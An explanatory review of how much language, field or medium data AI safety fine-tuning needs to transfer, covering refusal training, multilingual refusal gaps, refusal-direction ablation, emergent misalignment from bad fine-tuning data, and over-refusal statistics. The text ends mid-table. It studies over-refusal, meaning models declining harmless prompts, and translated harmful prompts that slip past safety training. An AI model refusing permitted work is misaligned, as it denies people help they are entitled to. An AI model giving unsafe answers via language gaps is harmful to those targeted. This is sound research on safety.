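# How much data in a language, field or medium AI safety training needs in order to transfer

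## What is safety fine-tuning, and what does it mean for it to transfer?

Safety fine-tuning is the part of a language model's training in which developers teach it to refuse harmful requests or handle them safely. It comes after pretraining, the much longer stage in which the model learns from a very large body of text. Most safety fine-tuning examples are in English. But people use the finished models in many other languages, in specialised fields, and through images and speech, and developers rely on the safe behaviour carrying over. Safety fine-tuning transfers when the model also behaves safely in a target, meaning a language, field or medium that had little or no part in the fine-tuning.

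In *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 studies and concluded that safety learned in English does not carry over reliably to other languages. They attribute this to several causes, including uneven pretraining text and a shortage of training examples in those languages. If scarce data is the cause, transfer may break down below some amount of data, either abruptly or gradually.

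### How a model learns to refuse

During pretraining, a model learns only to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in text such as web pages. If a model fresh from pretraining is given the harmful request "Write a text message that tricks an elderly person into giving up a bank password", it will continue in whatever way its training text makes likely. Because nothing in the training objective favours a safe continuation, the model could produce a list of similar requests, a bank's warning about fraud, or the scam message itself.

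*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the sequence of further steps that many developers later used. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers to a set of prompts (about 13,000 in this case) and the model learns to imitate the answers. For the bank-password request, a good answer would be a refusal, perhaps with an offer to explain how such scams work.

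The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model produces several answers to the same prompt and people rank them. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those rankings and gives any answer a single score. Reinforcement learning then shifts the language model towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Ouyang and colleagues told their workers to put helpfulness first when ranking training answers, so they were not mainly training the model to refuse. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to harmlessness as well. According to *Constitutional AI* (2022), workers wrote prompts likely to draw out harmful answers, then marked the more harmless of two replies. If a prompt asks for a scam message and one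 reply drafts it while the other declines, the worker picks the second, and the reward model learns to score such refusals higher.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, drops the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Each training item is a prompt *x* with a preferred answer *y_w* and a dispreferred one *y_l*. Here *x* is the bank-password request, *y_w* a refusal and *y_l* the scam message. For any answer *y*, let ρ(*y*) be its probability under the model in training divided by its probability under a frozen copy from before DPO. Training minimises this quantity, averaged over all the pairs:

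$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\rho(y_w)}{\rho(y_l)}\right)$$

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss keeps the model close to the frozen copy. At the start the two models are identical, so ρ equals 1 for both answers and the loss is about 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training makes the refusal ten times more likely and the scam message one-tenth as likely, the loss falls to about 0.49.

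DPO's formula uses only the gap between the two answers, so DPO can meet its objective without making the refusal well written. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in Hausa, a West African language. After DPO, the paper's models refused every harmful test prompt, but a grading model rated 94 to 95% of the refusals as low-quality Hausa.

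DPO is still used for safety training. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes two ways of building the pairs. In one, a person writes the refusal and the model's own answer is used as the rejected answer. In the other, the model is instructed to write the refusal itself. The training method matters when counting data, because "1,000 safety examples" can mean 1,000 refusals to imitate in one experiment and 1,000 pairs of answers in another.

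### One request, four forms

Suppose a model was safety fine-tuned only on English text and reliably refuses the bank-password request in English. A user could make the same request in Swahili: "Andika ujumbe wa kumdanganya mzee ili atoe nenosiri la benki yake." A user could also type the English sentence into an image, upload it, and ask the model to follow the written instruction. Or a company could use the model as an agent, a system that carries out a task through a series of actions. The company could give it an email account and a list of customers, and tell it to write to everyone over 70 and get them to confirm their passwords.

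The intended harm is nearly the same in each case. The Swahili request uses words that don't appear in the safety examples, and the picture contains the same words but presents them to the model as an image. The agent gets no single question that it could decline, and several of its steps, such as sorting a customer list by age, look innocent on their own. Safety fine-tuning has transferred to a target if the model also handles the request safely there.

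Ouyang and colleagues found an early sign that transfer was possible. They reported that their model sometimes followed instructions in other languages, although over 96% of its fine-tuning data was in English. This was evidence about following instructions, not refusing them.

How safely a recent model responds in English does not reliably predict how safely it responds in other languages. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) tested open models on 200 harmful English prompts and on translated versions in 60 languages. Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct gave no unsafe answers to the English prompts but gave unsafe answers to 13.7% of the translations. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 13.0% of the English prompts and 5.3% of the translations.

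Outsiders can seldom be sure that a model's safety behaviour has transferred. A model that refuses harmful requests in Swahili may have generalised from English training data, or its developer may have trained it on Swahili refusals without disclosing this. Experiments that control the training data therefore provide the clearest evidence of transfer.

### Resource levels

A language's resource level is how much text is available in it for training. The relevant figure for a given model is how much of the language was in its pretraining data. Developers usually do not publish that figure, so researchers use proxies.

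Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, grouped languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages from which many developers draw pretraining text. The high-resource group, with shares above 1%, consists of English, German, French, Spanish, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Russian, Chinese and Japanese. The medium group, between 0.1% and 1%, consists of Arabic, Korean, Thai, Greek, Hebrew, Hindi and Persian. Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba fall below 0.1%. Refusal of harmful prompts drops from the first group to the last, but the researchers chose round numbers as cut-offs rather than looking for a break in behaviour. They call the measure coarse. It doesn't show whether a developer has filtered the archive heavily, added books, or repeated the text of a rare language many times.

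An older scheme, from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020), sorts languages into six classes by how much raw text and labelled data they have. It measures raw text by the number of Wikipedia pages, and labelled data, meaning text that people have annotated for some task, by the number of datasets in two large catalogues.

| Class | Name | Examples | Share of languages | Speakers |
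|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Left-Behinds | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 88.17% | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | The Scraping-Bys | Cherokee, Fijian | 8.93% | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | The Hopefuls | Zulu, Swahili | 0.76% | 300 million |
| 3 | The Rising Stars | Indonesian, Hebrew | 1.13% | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | The Underdogs | Russian, Korean | 0.72% | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | The Winners | English, Spanish | 0.28% | 2.5 billion |

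The two schemes roughly agree, though they differ on some languages. Russian and Korean are both in class 4, but by share of Common Crawl, Russian is high-resource and Korean is medium-resource. Other papers classify languages differently. *MaXIFE* (2025), a test of instruction-following in 23 languages, combines number of speakers, digital infrastructure, available software and how much a language benefits from related languages, then adjusts the result on the advice of linguists and native speakers.

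The number of speakers is, on its own, a poor guide to a language's resource class. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) lists Yoruba, with 47 million native speakers, in class 2 and Polish, with 40 million, in class 4. Tajik has about eight times as many speakers as Bashkir, and both are in class 1.

*Shoulders of Giants* (2024) counted each language's resources on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets, and found that English was an outlier even within class 5, the class with the most resources. A study that compares English with "other high-resource languages" is therefore comparing very different amounts of data.

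### How researchers score safety

A safety test needs both harmful and harmless prompts. The refusal rate is the share of prompts that a model declines, and researchers should report it separately for the two sets because a refusal is correct only for the harmful ones. Refusing harmless prompts is called over-refusal. The unsafe-answer rate, which papers usually call attack success rate, is the share of harmful prompts that get an unsafe answer.

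Testing only on harmful prompts can be badly misleading. In tests by Aziz and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, refused similar shares of harmful prompts in Yoruba (43.5%) and Sinhala (41.4%). But it also refused 39.8% of harmless prompts in Yoruba, compared with 11.6% in Sinhala, so in Yoruba it barely distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones.

Newer models show the same trade-off. Neuwinger and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, gave unsafe answers to 0.4% of translated harmful prompts but refused 31.8% of harmless ones. Some of those refusals may be defensible, because the human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels.

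A model can fail to refuse a harmful prompt and still say nothing dangerous. In Ivanova's tests, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct failed to refuse 24% of harmful prompts in Belarusian, but its unsafe-answer rate was 16%. Some papers, as a shortcut, count every response that isn't a refusal as unsafe.

Researchers mostly use another language model, called a model judge, to mark answers because there can be thousands of them in dozens of languages. Aziz and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had people check 600 of its verdicts on answers in the six low-resource languages. The people agreed with 92.5%. In 32 of the 45 disagreements, the judge had wrongly counted an answer as a refusal, so its errors made models look somewhat safer than they were.

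The choice of judge can matter far more than that. GPT-4o-mini classified 50.5% of a set of Korean answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as refusals. On the same answers, the refusal rate was 7 points higher with Qwen3Guard as the judge and 45 points higher with PolyGuard. Two papers could therefore report refusal rates that far apart just because they used different judges.

Garbled answers also distort the results, most of all in the languages with the least data. A model that writes a language badly may reply to the bank-password request with broken sentences or in the wrong language, neither refusing nor helping. Aziz and colleagues told their judge to count such replies as non-refusals unless they clearly declined, which lowers the refusal rate. In the Hausa study, Lemofouet and colleagues asked their judge only whether a reply was safe or unsafe, so nonsense counts as safe.

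Before any extra training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a 100% refusal rate on their 500 harmful Hausa prompts. The judge rated 96.2% of those "refusals" as low quality, and when the researchers read them, they found that the model had often failed to engage with the prompt. Aziz and colleagues used the other marking rule, and the same model scored 4.4% in Amharic. The languages and prompts also differ, but the marking rule probably explains much of the gap. A plot of refusal rate against the amount of pretraining data could therefore fall sharply at the low-data end under one rule and rise sharply there under the other, even if the model behaved the same way.

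### Activations, the harmfulness direction and separability

Researchers can measure a model's internal state before it answers, as well as its behaviour. A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers, each of which produces long lists of numbers called activations. Prompts that the model treats alike tend to have similar activations. One can think of each prompt as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

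Suppose a model's activations had only two dimensions, so that each English prompt could be plotted as a dot on graph paper. The harmless prompts form a cloud centred on (1, 1), and the harmful ones form a cloud centred on (7, 9). The harmfulness direction is the arrow from the first centre to the second. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) computed this direction by subtracting the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones, and called it the refusal direction.

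Aziz and colleagues scale the arrow to length 1, which gives (0.6, 0.8) in the example. They then multiply each of a prompt's coordinates by the matching part of the arrow and add the results. The sum is the prompt's harmfulness score, which measures how far its dot lies along the arrow. The centre of the harmful cloud scores 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 9 = 11.4, and the centre of the harmless cloud scores 1.4.

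This direction also plays a causal role in refusal. When Aziz and colleagues removed it from the activations in the middle layers of their Qwen model, the model almost entirely stopped refusing in the high-resource languages.

Separability is how well harmful and harmless prompts can be distinguished by their activations. A common measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Another measure is the silhouette score, which is high when the activations for each kind of prompt form a tight cluster and the two clusters are far apart.

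*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) plots models' activations for harmful and harmless prompts in two dimensions. The two groups formed clearly separate clusters in English but were closer together in other languages. The harmful prompts that the models answered fell between the clusters.

High separability does not guarantee refusal. On the same graph paper, Swahili prompts might centre on (0, 0) if harmless and (4, 5) if harmful, giving average scores of 0 and 6.4. The two clouds may not overlap at all, but if the model refuses only when the score passes 8, it will refuse the typical harmful prompt in English and answer it in Swahili. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Wang and colleagues measured a higher silhouette score for Yoruba (0.32) than for German (0.22), yet the model complied with 82.9% of harmful prompts in Yoruba and 3.5%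 in German.

Separability also depends on which harmless prompts a researcher picks. Wang and colleagues took theirs from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and Aziz and colleagues built on the same set. Requests for scams and requests for recipes could be separable by topic alone, even if the model doesn't represent harm. A stricter test uses hard negatives, which are harmless prompts worded to resemble harmful ones, such as "Write a text message that warns an elderly person against giving up a bank password." Neuwinger and colleagues produce closely matched prompts in bulk. They cut the harmful phrases out of a prompt, translate the rest, and fill the gaps once with harmful content and once with harmless content.

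## What would count as a threshold?

A threshold is a level of data or representation quality at which transfer changes abruptly, not merely quickly. "Data" could mean pretraining text or safety examples in the target language, field or medium, such as Swahili web pages or Swahili refusals. Representation quality is how well a model's activations reflect the harm in a prompt, such as one in Swahili. Researchers measure it with the harmfulness score and separability.

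Developers can choose how much text and how many safety examples to use, at least up to what exists. They can't set representation quality directly, because it results from training. A threshold in one of these quantities may not show up in another. For example, a model's representation of harm in Swahili might improve gradually as developers add text, with refusals appearing suddenly once the representation is good enough. Or the representation might change suddenly at some amount of text.

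### Possible dose-response curves

A dose-response curve plots safe behaviour against the amount of data while everything else stays fixed. The data axis is usually logarithmic, so each step along it multiplies the data by ten. If the plot is a straight line, every tenfold cut in data lowers the refusal rate by the same number of percentage points.

Under a power law, every tenfold cut multiplies the failures by the same factor. This is a natural candidate because pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, tends to follow a power law. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the most widely used form:

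$$L(N,D) = e + \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), *D* is the amount of data, and *e* is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. Researchers estimate the other constants from training runs.

A logistic curve is S-shaped, with flat ends and a steep middle. A step jumps from one level to another at a single point. A kink is flat up to some point and then starts to climb, without a jump. The invented refusal rates below show how these curves differ around a supposed threshold at 100 million tokens of target text.

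| Curve | 10 million tokens | 90 million | 110 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 25% | 49% | 51% | 75% |
| Power law | 21% | 49% | 51% | 68% |
| Logistic | 10% | 47% | 52% | 90% |
| Kink | 10% | 10% | 12% | 50% |
| Step | 10% | 10% | 90% | 90% |

Only the step changes abruptly at 100 million tokens. But a researcher who tested only the smallest and largest amounts could not tell it from the logistic curve, because both would give refusal rates of 10% and 90%. With the kink, extra text starts to help at a specific point, but crossing that point changes the refusal rate by only a couple of percentage points.

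### How a steady decline can look like a collapse

Suppose again that a model refuses a prompt whenever its harmfulness score passes a fixed cutoff. Scores for harmful prompts in any one language follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and each tenfold cut in pretraining text lowers their mean by one standard deviation. The refusal rate is the part of the bell curve above the cutoff:

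$$\text{refusal rate} = \Phi\left(\frac{\text{mean score} - \text{cutoff}}{\text{standard deviation}}\right)$$

The function Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given number of standard deviations above its mean.

Suppose the mean internal signal is 2 standard deviations above the cutoff in a language with 1 billion tokens, so the model refuses 98% of harmful prompts. At 100 million tokens, the mean is 1 standard deviation above the cutoff and refusal is 84%. At 10 million, the mean is at the cutoff and refusal is 50%, and at 1 million it is 1 standard deviation below and refusal is 16%. The signal weakens by the same amount each time, but refusal drops by 14, 34 and then 34 percentage points. Someone who saw only the refusal rates might conclude that safety had suddenly broken down.

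How steep the fall looks also depends on how much the test prompts' scores vary. If the scores were half as spread out, the same four means would give refusal rates of almost 100%, 98%, 50% and 2%. If every prompt had the same score, the curve would be a true step.

The example resembles what researchers have found in real models. Aziz and colleagues found that harmfulness scores shift downward in low-resource languages, and *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, describes harm signals that are present but too weak to trigger refusal.

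A model's internal activations can also change before its measured behaviour does. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples that mixed good answers with bad ones. They tracked a "toxic persona" feature, a pattern in the activations that they had linked to morally questionable characters. The feature's activation rose substantially when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the model still scored 0% on their test of malicious behaviour. Malicious behaviour appeared when 25% of the examples were bad for health advice, and 75% for computer code. The test used 44 prompts and a grader with its own cutoff, so a more sensitive test might have detected the change in behaviour at a lower percentage of bad examples.

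### The dispute over "emergent abilities"

Researchers have argued over a similar problem in measuring models' abilities. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. In the cases they collected, performance stayed near chance up to a critical scale and then rose well above chance. On a test of short arithmetic problems, for example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, where performance jumped. Wei and colleagues plotted performance against computing power and model size but not the amount of data, because many developers had trained their models of every size on the same number of examples. Their cases are therefore only an analogy for data thresholds.

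Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps came from the scoring. For example, a scorer may mark a sum with a five-digit answer correct only if all five digits are right. If the model gets each digit right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*⁵. As *p* rises evenly from 50% to 60, 70, 80 and 90%, the score goes from 3% to 8, 17, 33 and 59%. The average number of wrong digits falls in a straight line over the same range, from 2.5 to 0.5. The score curves more sharply for longer answers. The same arithmetic would apply to an agent that has to act safely at each of ten steps. 99% safety per step would give 90% overall, but 90% per step would give only 35%.

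Multiple-choice tests can produce a jump in another way. The usual score is 1 if the model gives the right option the highest probability and 0 otherwise, so a tiny shift in probability can flip it. Schaeffer and colleagues looked at an annotated list of emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and found that over 92% of them appeared under either this score or exact matching. When they rescored Google's LaMDA models with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer, the jumps they had selected disappeared.

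They also created a jump on purpose. They trained networks of different sizes to compress and rebuild images, and the average error shrank smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images whose error fell below a cutoff, the count rose sharply. A refusal rate is much like that count, since each prompt is scored as either refused or not.

Wei and colleagues had already discussed this explanation and thought it incomplete. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss improved even among small models whose scores were no better than chance, but this did not explain why the scores rose sharply where they did or let anyone predict that point. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some reported emergent abilities were mirages, not that such abilities are impossible. A steep drop in refusals can still be harmful when an internal measure changes smoothly, but the steepness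 alone is poor evidence of an abrupt change inside the model.

### Jumps that survive a continuous metric

Some sharp changes remain after researchers switch to a continuous measure. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 datasets. On eight, performance improved steadily as pretraining loss fell. On the other four, which contained exam questions and mathematical word problems, models of every size performed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2. For the two exam datasets, Du and colleagues also measured the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score, and the turning point stayed at the same loss. Performance climbed gradually past that point, so the abrupt change was in the rate of improvement. The threshold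 is also a level of loss rather than an amount of data.

The closest evidence on amounts of data comes from Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They mixed invented biographies into web text and varied the share of biographies. Models with 410 million parameters recalled almost none of the facts when biographies made up 30% of the text, and about 80% of them at 40%. The transition also appeared in validation loss, a continuous measure. The researchers tested no shares between 30% and 40%, so the change could be a step or a very steep slope. They tested models with 70 million parameters at eight shares. Recall in these models stayed near zero up to 25% and improved steadily above 30%, which looks more like a kink.

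Gu and colleagues explain the pattern by limited capacity. A model has room for only so much information, and training favours whatever reduces the overall loss most. Below a certain share, the biographies aren't worth the space. The theory predicts that the frequency at which a model starts to learn a fact is lower for larger models, in proportion to:

$$\frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}}$$

Here *M* is model size and α describes how quickly loss on web text falls as models grow. In their experiments the exponent was 1.152, so doubling a model's size cut the required frequency by slightly more than half.

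Training for longer barely helped. When biographies made up 20% of the training data, the 70-million-parameter model was trained on each one about 3,000 times and still recalled almost none of them. If languages worked the same way, the share of Swahili in the pretraining text could matter more than the number of Swahili pages. That is far from certain, because a language is not a list of unrelated facts. Gu and colleagues also expect transitions to be less visible in varied real-world data, because different pieces of knowledge would have different thresholds.

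Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that randomness in training, such as in the model's starting values, can also produce a sharp jump. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, reset its last layers at random 80 times, and continued training each copy on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored near zero because they failed to answer in the required format. Above 20%, every copy scored at about chance level or better. At 10%, the copies split into two groups, one near zero and one at chance level or higher.

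The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues measured loss instead of accuracy, so the choice of accuracy as the metric had not created them. In their related experiments on addition, individual runs tended to either succeed or fail, but the probability of success mostly changed gradually with model size. If safety transfer works like this, a developer who trains one model near the critical amount of data could get a very different result from a second run on the same data.

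Other work supports this. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including the models' vocabulary and word length, change abruptly at the same time. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found that sudden improvements, curves that change direction and curves with no trend are all common. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), as few as 39% of tasks improve predictably with scale, and better metrics reduce the irregularity without removing it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, reaches a similar conclusion about metrics. According to the review, researchers have not yet solved the problem of telling which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in the model's mechanisms.

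### What can fake or hide a threshold

Grouping languages into tiers can make a steady decline look like a sudden drop. In tests by Aziz and colleagues, the average refusal rate for harmful prompts was 87.9% in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource languages. The second drop is about four times as large as the first. But the medium tier covers only a tenfold range of Common Crawl shares, while the low tier includes every language below 0.1%. Its languages could be several factors of ten below the medium tier, so a fairly steady decline could produce much of the gap. Tiers can also hide a real sudden drop by averaging the languages on either side of it. Because papers define "low-resource" inconsistently, as Ivanova points out, an apparent drop between tiers may fall in different places in different papers.

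Ceiling effects produce the same illusion even without tiers. In the cutoff example, a fall in the mean from 4 to 3 standard deviations above the cutoff would lower the refusal rate by only about a tenth of a percentage point, so the curve would look flat and the later fall would look sudden. Small test sets can similarly hide gradual change when refusal rates are near zero. If a model refuses 0.5% of harmful prompts, a test with 100 prompts has a 61% chance of recording no refusals. When Schaeffer and colleagues added more questions to arithmetic tests, small models that had appeared to score zero turned out to perform above chance.

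A score that combines easy and hard prompts can also appear to have a threshold even when the separate curves for each are smoother. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, shows this and recommends separating items by difficulty and looking for internal measures that change before the visible jump.

Another weakness of comparisons between languages is that there are few languages to compare. Aziz and colleagues had six in their lowest tier. These differ in script, grammar and similarity to better-resourced languages, as well as in the amount of text. One or two unusual languages near a supposed threshold could create or hide it.

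Counting garbled answers as safe distorts a curve most if such answers become more common as the amount of data falls. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) checked answers from models with 3 to 14 billion parameters after a model judge had labelled them non-harmful. Genuine refusals made up 70.1% of these answers in English but only 23.3% in Lao, where 71.2% were failures such as misunderstandings or unusable text.

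Results from a single seed can wrongly suggest either a threshold or smooth improvement. On a counting task, Zhao and colleagues picked out one seed whose results improved smoothly with model size and another whose results jumped, with the same data and training settings.

### How to tell a step from a slope

A convincing experiment would vary one quantity and fix the others. To test the effect of pretraining text, researchers could train the same small model repeatedly with Swahili making up between 0.001% and 10% of the text, at three levels per tenfold increase. That gives 13 levels, or 130 training runs with ten seeds at each level. Every model would train on the same total amount of text and then get the same safety fine-tuning in English. To test the effect of safety examples, the researchers would start from one pretrained model and vary only the number of Swahili examples in the fine-tuning.

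After each run, researchers would measure how often the model refuses harmful prompts, harmless prompts and hard negatives in Swahili. They would also record continuous measures, such as the probability the model gives to a refusal, the harmfulness score and separability. If the refusal rate jumped while the continuous measures all changed smoothly, the likely cause would be a cutoff like the one in the example. If the internal measures jumped at the same amount of data, that would suggest a change in the representation.

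A quick check for abruptness is the emergence score, which Schaeffer and colleagues took from BIG-Bench. It divides the total change in performance by the typical change between neighbouring points (the square root of the median squared change). Refusal rates of 16, 50, 84 and 98% give a score of 2.4, while rates of 10, 11, 97 and 98% give 88. But the score depends on which points the researchers measure. If they tested the cutoff example at only four points, with the mean 3 and 2 standard deviations below the cutoff and 2 and 3 above it, the same smooth curve would score about 47.

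Fitting curves uses more of the information. Statisticians have standard tools for this, called threshold regression. *First-passage-based boundary estimation in functional data* gives the usual formula for a kink:

$$Y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 Z + \beta_2 \max(0, Z - \tau) + \varepsilon$$

In this setting *Y* would be the refusal rate, *Z* the logarithm of the amount of data, τ the threshold and ε random error. The slope is β₁ below the threshold and β₁ + β₂ above it. To find τ, a researcher tries many values and keeps the one that gives the smallest sum of squared errors. A step model replaces the last term before the error with a constant that applies only above τ. Fong, Huang and colleagues (2017) provide software, *chngpt*, that fits and tests four common threshold models, and illustrate them with data on immune responses and mother-to-child transmission of HIV.

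The researchers would fit the kink and the step alongside the straight line, the power law and the logistic curve. A curve that can place its threshold anywhere can fit random noise, so a good fit alone is weak evidence of a threshold. It is fairer to compare how well each curve predicts refusal at data levels left out of the fitting. The researchers should also look at the spread of results at each level, not just the average. If half the runs refuse nearly everything and half refuse almost nothing, the average is about 50%, even though no run refuses at close to that rate. Zhao and colleagues used a statistical check called Hartigan's dip test to confirm that their results formed more than one group.

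The most direct test for a threshold is to add data levels inside the steepest part of the curve. In the invented table, the logistic curve rises by 5 points between 90 and 110 million tokens and would rise by only 1 point between 98 and 102 million, while the step would still rise by 80 points. No finite number of levels can rule out an extremely steep slope, but developers can estimate how much the data must grow for the change to happen, which is what matters to them. In the cutoff example, moving from 10% refusal to 90% takes roughly 370 times as much data. If the same rise happened within a single doubling of the data, it would be a threshold for practical purposes.

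## How much fine-tuning data does it take to gain or lose safe behaviour?

A few hundred safety examples in English are usually enough for a model to refuse most plainly harmful requests in English. This is the baseline for judging transfer. If 500 English refusals make a model safe in English but not in Swahili, the fine-tuning worked but its effect did not transfer.

### The first few hundred examples

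Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, trained three models that had no safety fine-tuning on 20,000 everyday instructions from Alpaca. They added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples, each pairing a harmful instruction with a safe answer written by GPT-3.5, usually a refusal. When trained without safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Harmfulness began to fall with the first 100 examples, 0.5% of the training data, and 500 to 1,000 examples reduced it substantially.

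The main measure was a harmfulness score that a second model gave each answer on a continuous scale, so the gradual fall does not depend on a cutoff between safe and unsafe. But the researchers tested nothing between 0 and 100 examples, so they could have missed a jump there.

Newer models may need even fewer examples. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) took four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that had only been pretrained, and fine-tuned them on 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 safety examples from the same collection. With 256 examples, every model gave unsafe answers to at most 6% of the harmful prompts, and adding more made no consistent difference. Most of the improvement came below 256 examples, the smallest number tested, so the results can't show whether it was abrupt.

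The number of examples needed also depends on the model. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeated the older recipe with 20,000 everyday instructions and 1,000 refusals. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B then rejected more than 90% of harmful prompts, but the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B rejected only 75%.

Passing harder tests also seems to take more data. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, using 100, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 safety examples. Their tests included jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request, for instance as role-play. Training on 1,000 examples gave a much lower unsafe-answer rate than training on 100, with slightly more over-refusal.

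The content of the examples mattered at least as much as their number. Before safety fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter model gave unsafe answers to 63% of the test prompts. Fine-tuning it on 1,000 safe answers from a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, lowered the rate to 38%. When the researchers instructed DeepSeek-R1 to refuse more firmly and consistently, fine-tuning on 1,000 of its answers lowered the rate to 7%. Fine-tuning on a fixed refusal without reasoning left the rate at 63%.

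The main flaw in the first set was reasoning that rejected the harmful request but wavered over its disguise, such as whether to play the role the prompt assigned. A filter for unsafe answers did not catch these examples because they contained nothing harmful. In a comparison of training sets with 250 examples each, removing the wavering along with other risky patterns cut the unsafe-answer rate from 45% to 21%. Removing only the other patterns did not help. A threshold of "500 safety examples" would therefore mean little without a description of the examples.

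### Over-refusal keeps rising

Adding more safety examples can make a model refuse more harmless prompts even when it no longer makes the model safer. In experiments by Bianchi and colleagues, the model with 2,000 safety examples in its fine-tuning data gave over-cautious answers to more than half of 50 harmless prompts that sound unsafe, such as a question about where to shoot a photo.

Kim and Kim measured both effects at each amount of data. They also split the training answers into two parts, the refusal itself ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and the reasons for it, and trained separate models on each part. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

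| Safety examples | Unsafe answers (refusals only) | Over-refusal (refusals only) | Unsafe answers (reasons only) | Over-refusal (reasons only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 3% | 52% | 2% | 29% |
| 512 | 0% | 68% | 2% | 25% |
| 1,024 | 1% | 76% | 3% | 29% |
| 2,048 | 1% | 84% | 2% | 30% |

Training on eight times as many bare refusals improved safety by about 2 percentage points but raised over-refusal by 32 points. When the data gave only reasons, over-refusal hardly changed. The judge counted a helpful answer as an over-refusal if it included a warning, so the share of outright refusals was probably lower. Still, a developer who tested only harmful prompts would miss almost all of the difference between these models.

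Lu and colleagues offer an explanation. They tracked refusals during training and found that refusal of harmful prompts and of hard negatives rose together, with over-refusal passing 20%. When a model learns to refuse a prompt *x*, its probability of refusing another prompt *x′* changes roughly in proportion to how similar the two are:

$$\Delta P(\text{refusal} \mid x') \propto K(x', x)$$

*K* is large if training on either of two prompts would change the model's weights in much the same way. It was high between harmful prompts and hard negatives throughout training, so the model learned to refuse both.

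The same formula could explain transfer between languages, although Lu and colleagues did not test it on other languages. The higher the *K* for an English prompt and its Swahili translation, the more English refusals would carry over to Swahili. If *K* declined steadily from well-resourced languages to rare ones, so would the effect of each English example.

Adding harmless examples to the safety fine-tuning data reduces over-refusal but loses some of the safety gain. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, looked for jailbreaks that sometimes worked on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety fine-tuning. They trained it on the 1,194 that worked most often, each paired with a safe answer the model itself had produced. In a second version, they alternated these with an equal number of prompts that look like jailbreaks but ask for something harmless.

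| Training | Unsafe answers to jailbreaks | Refusals of harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks | Refusals of ordinary harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
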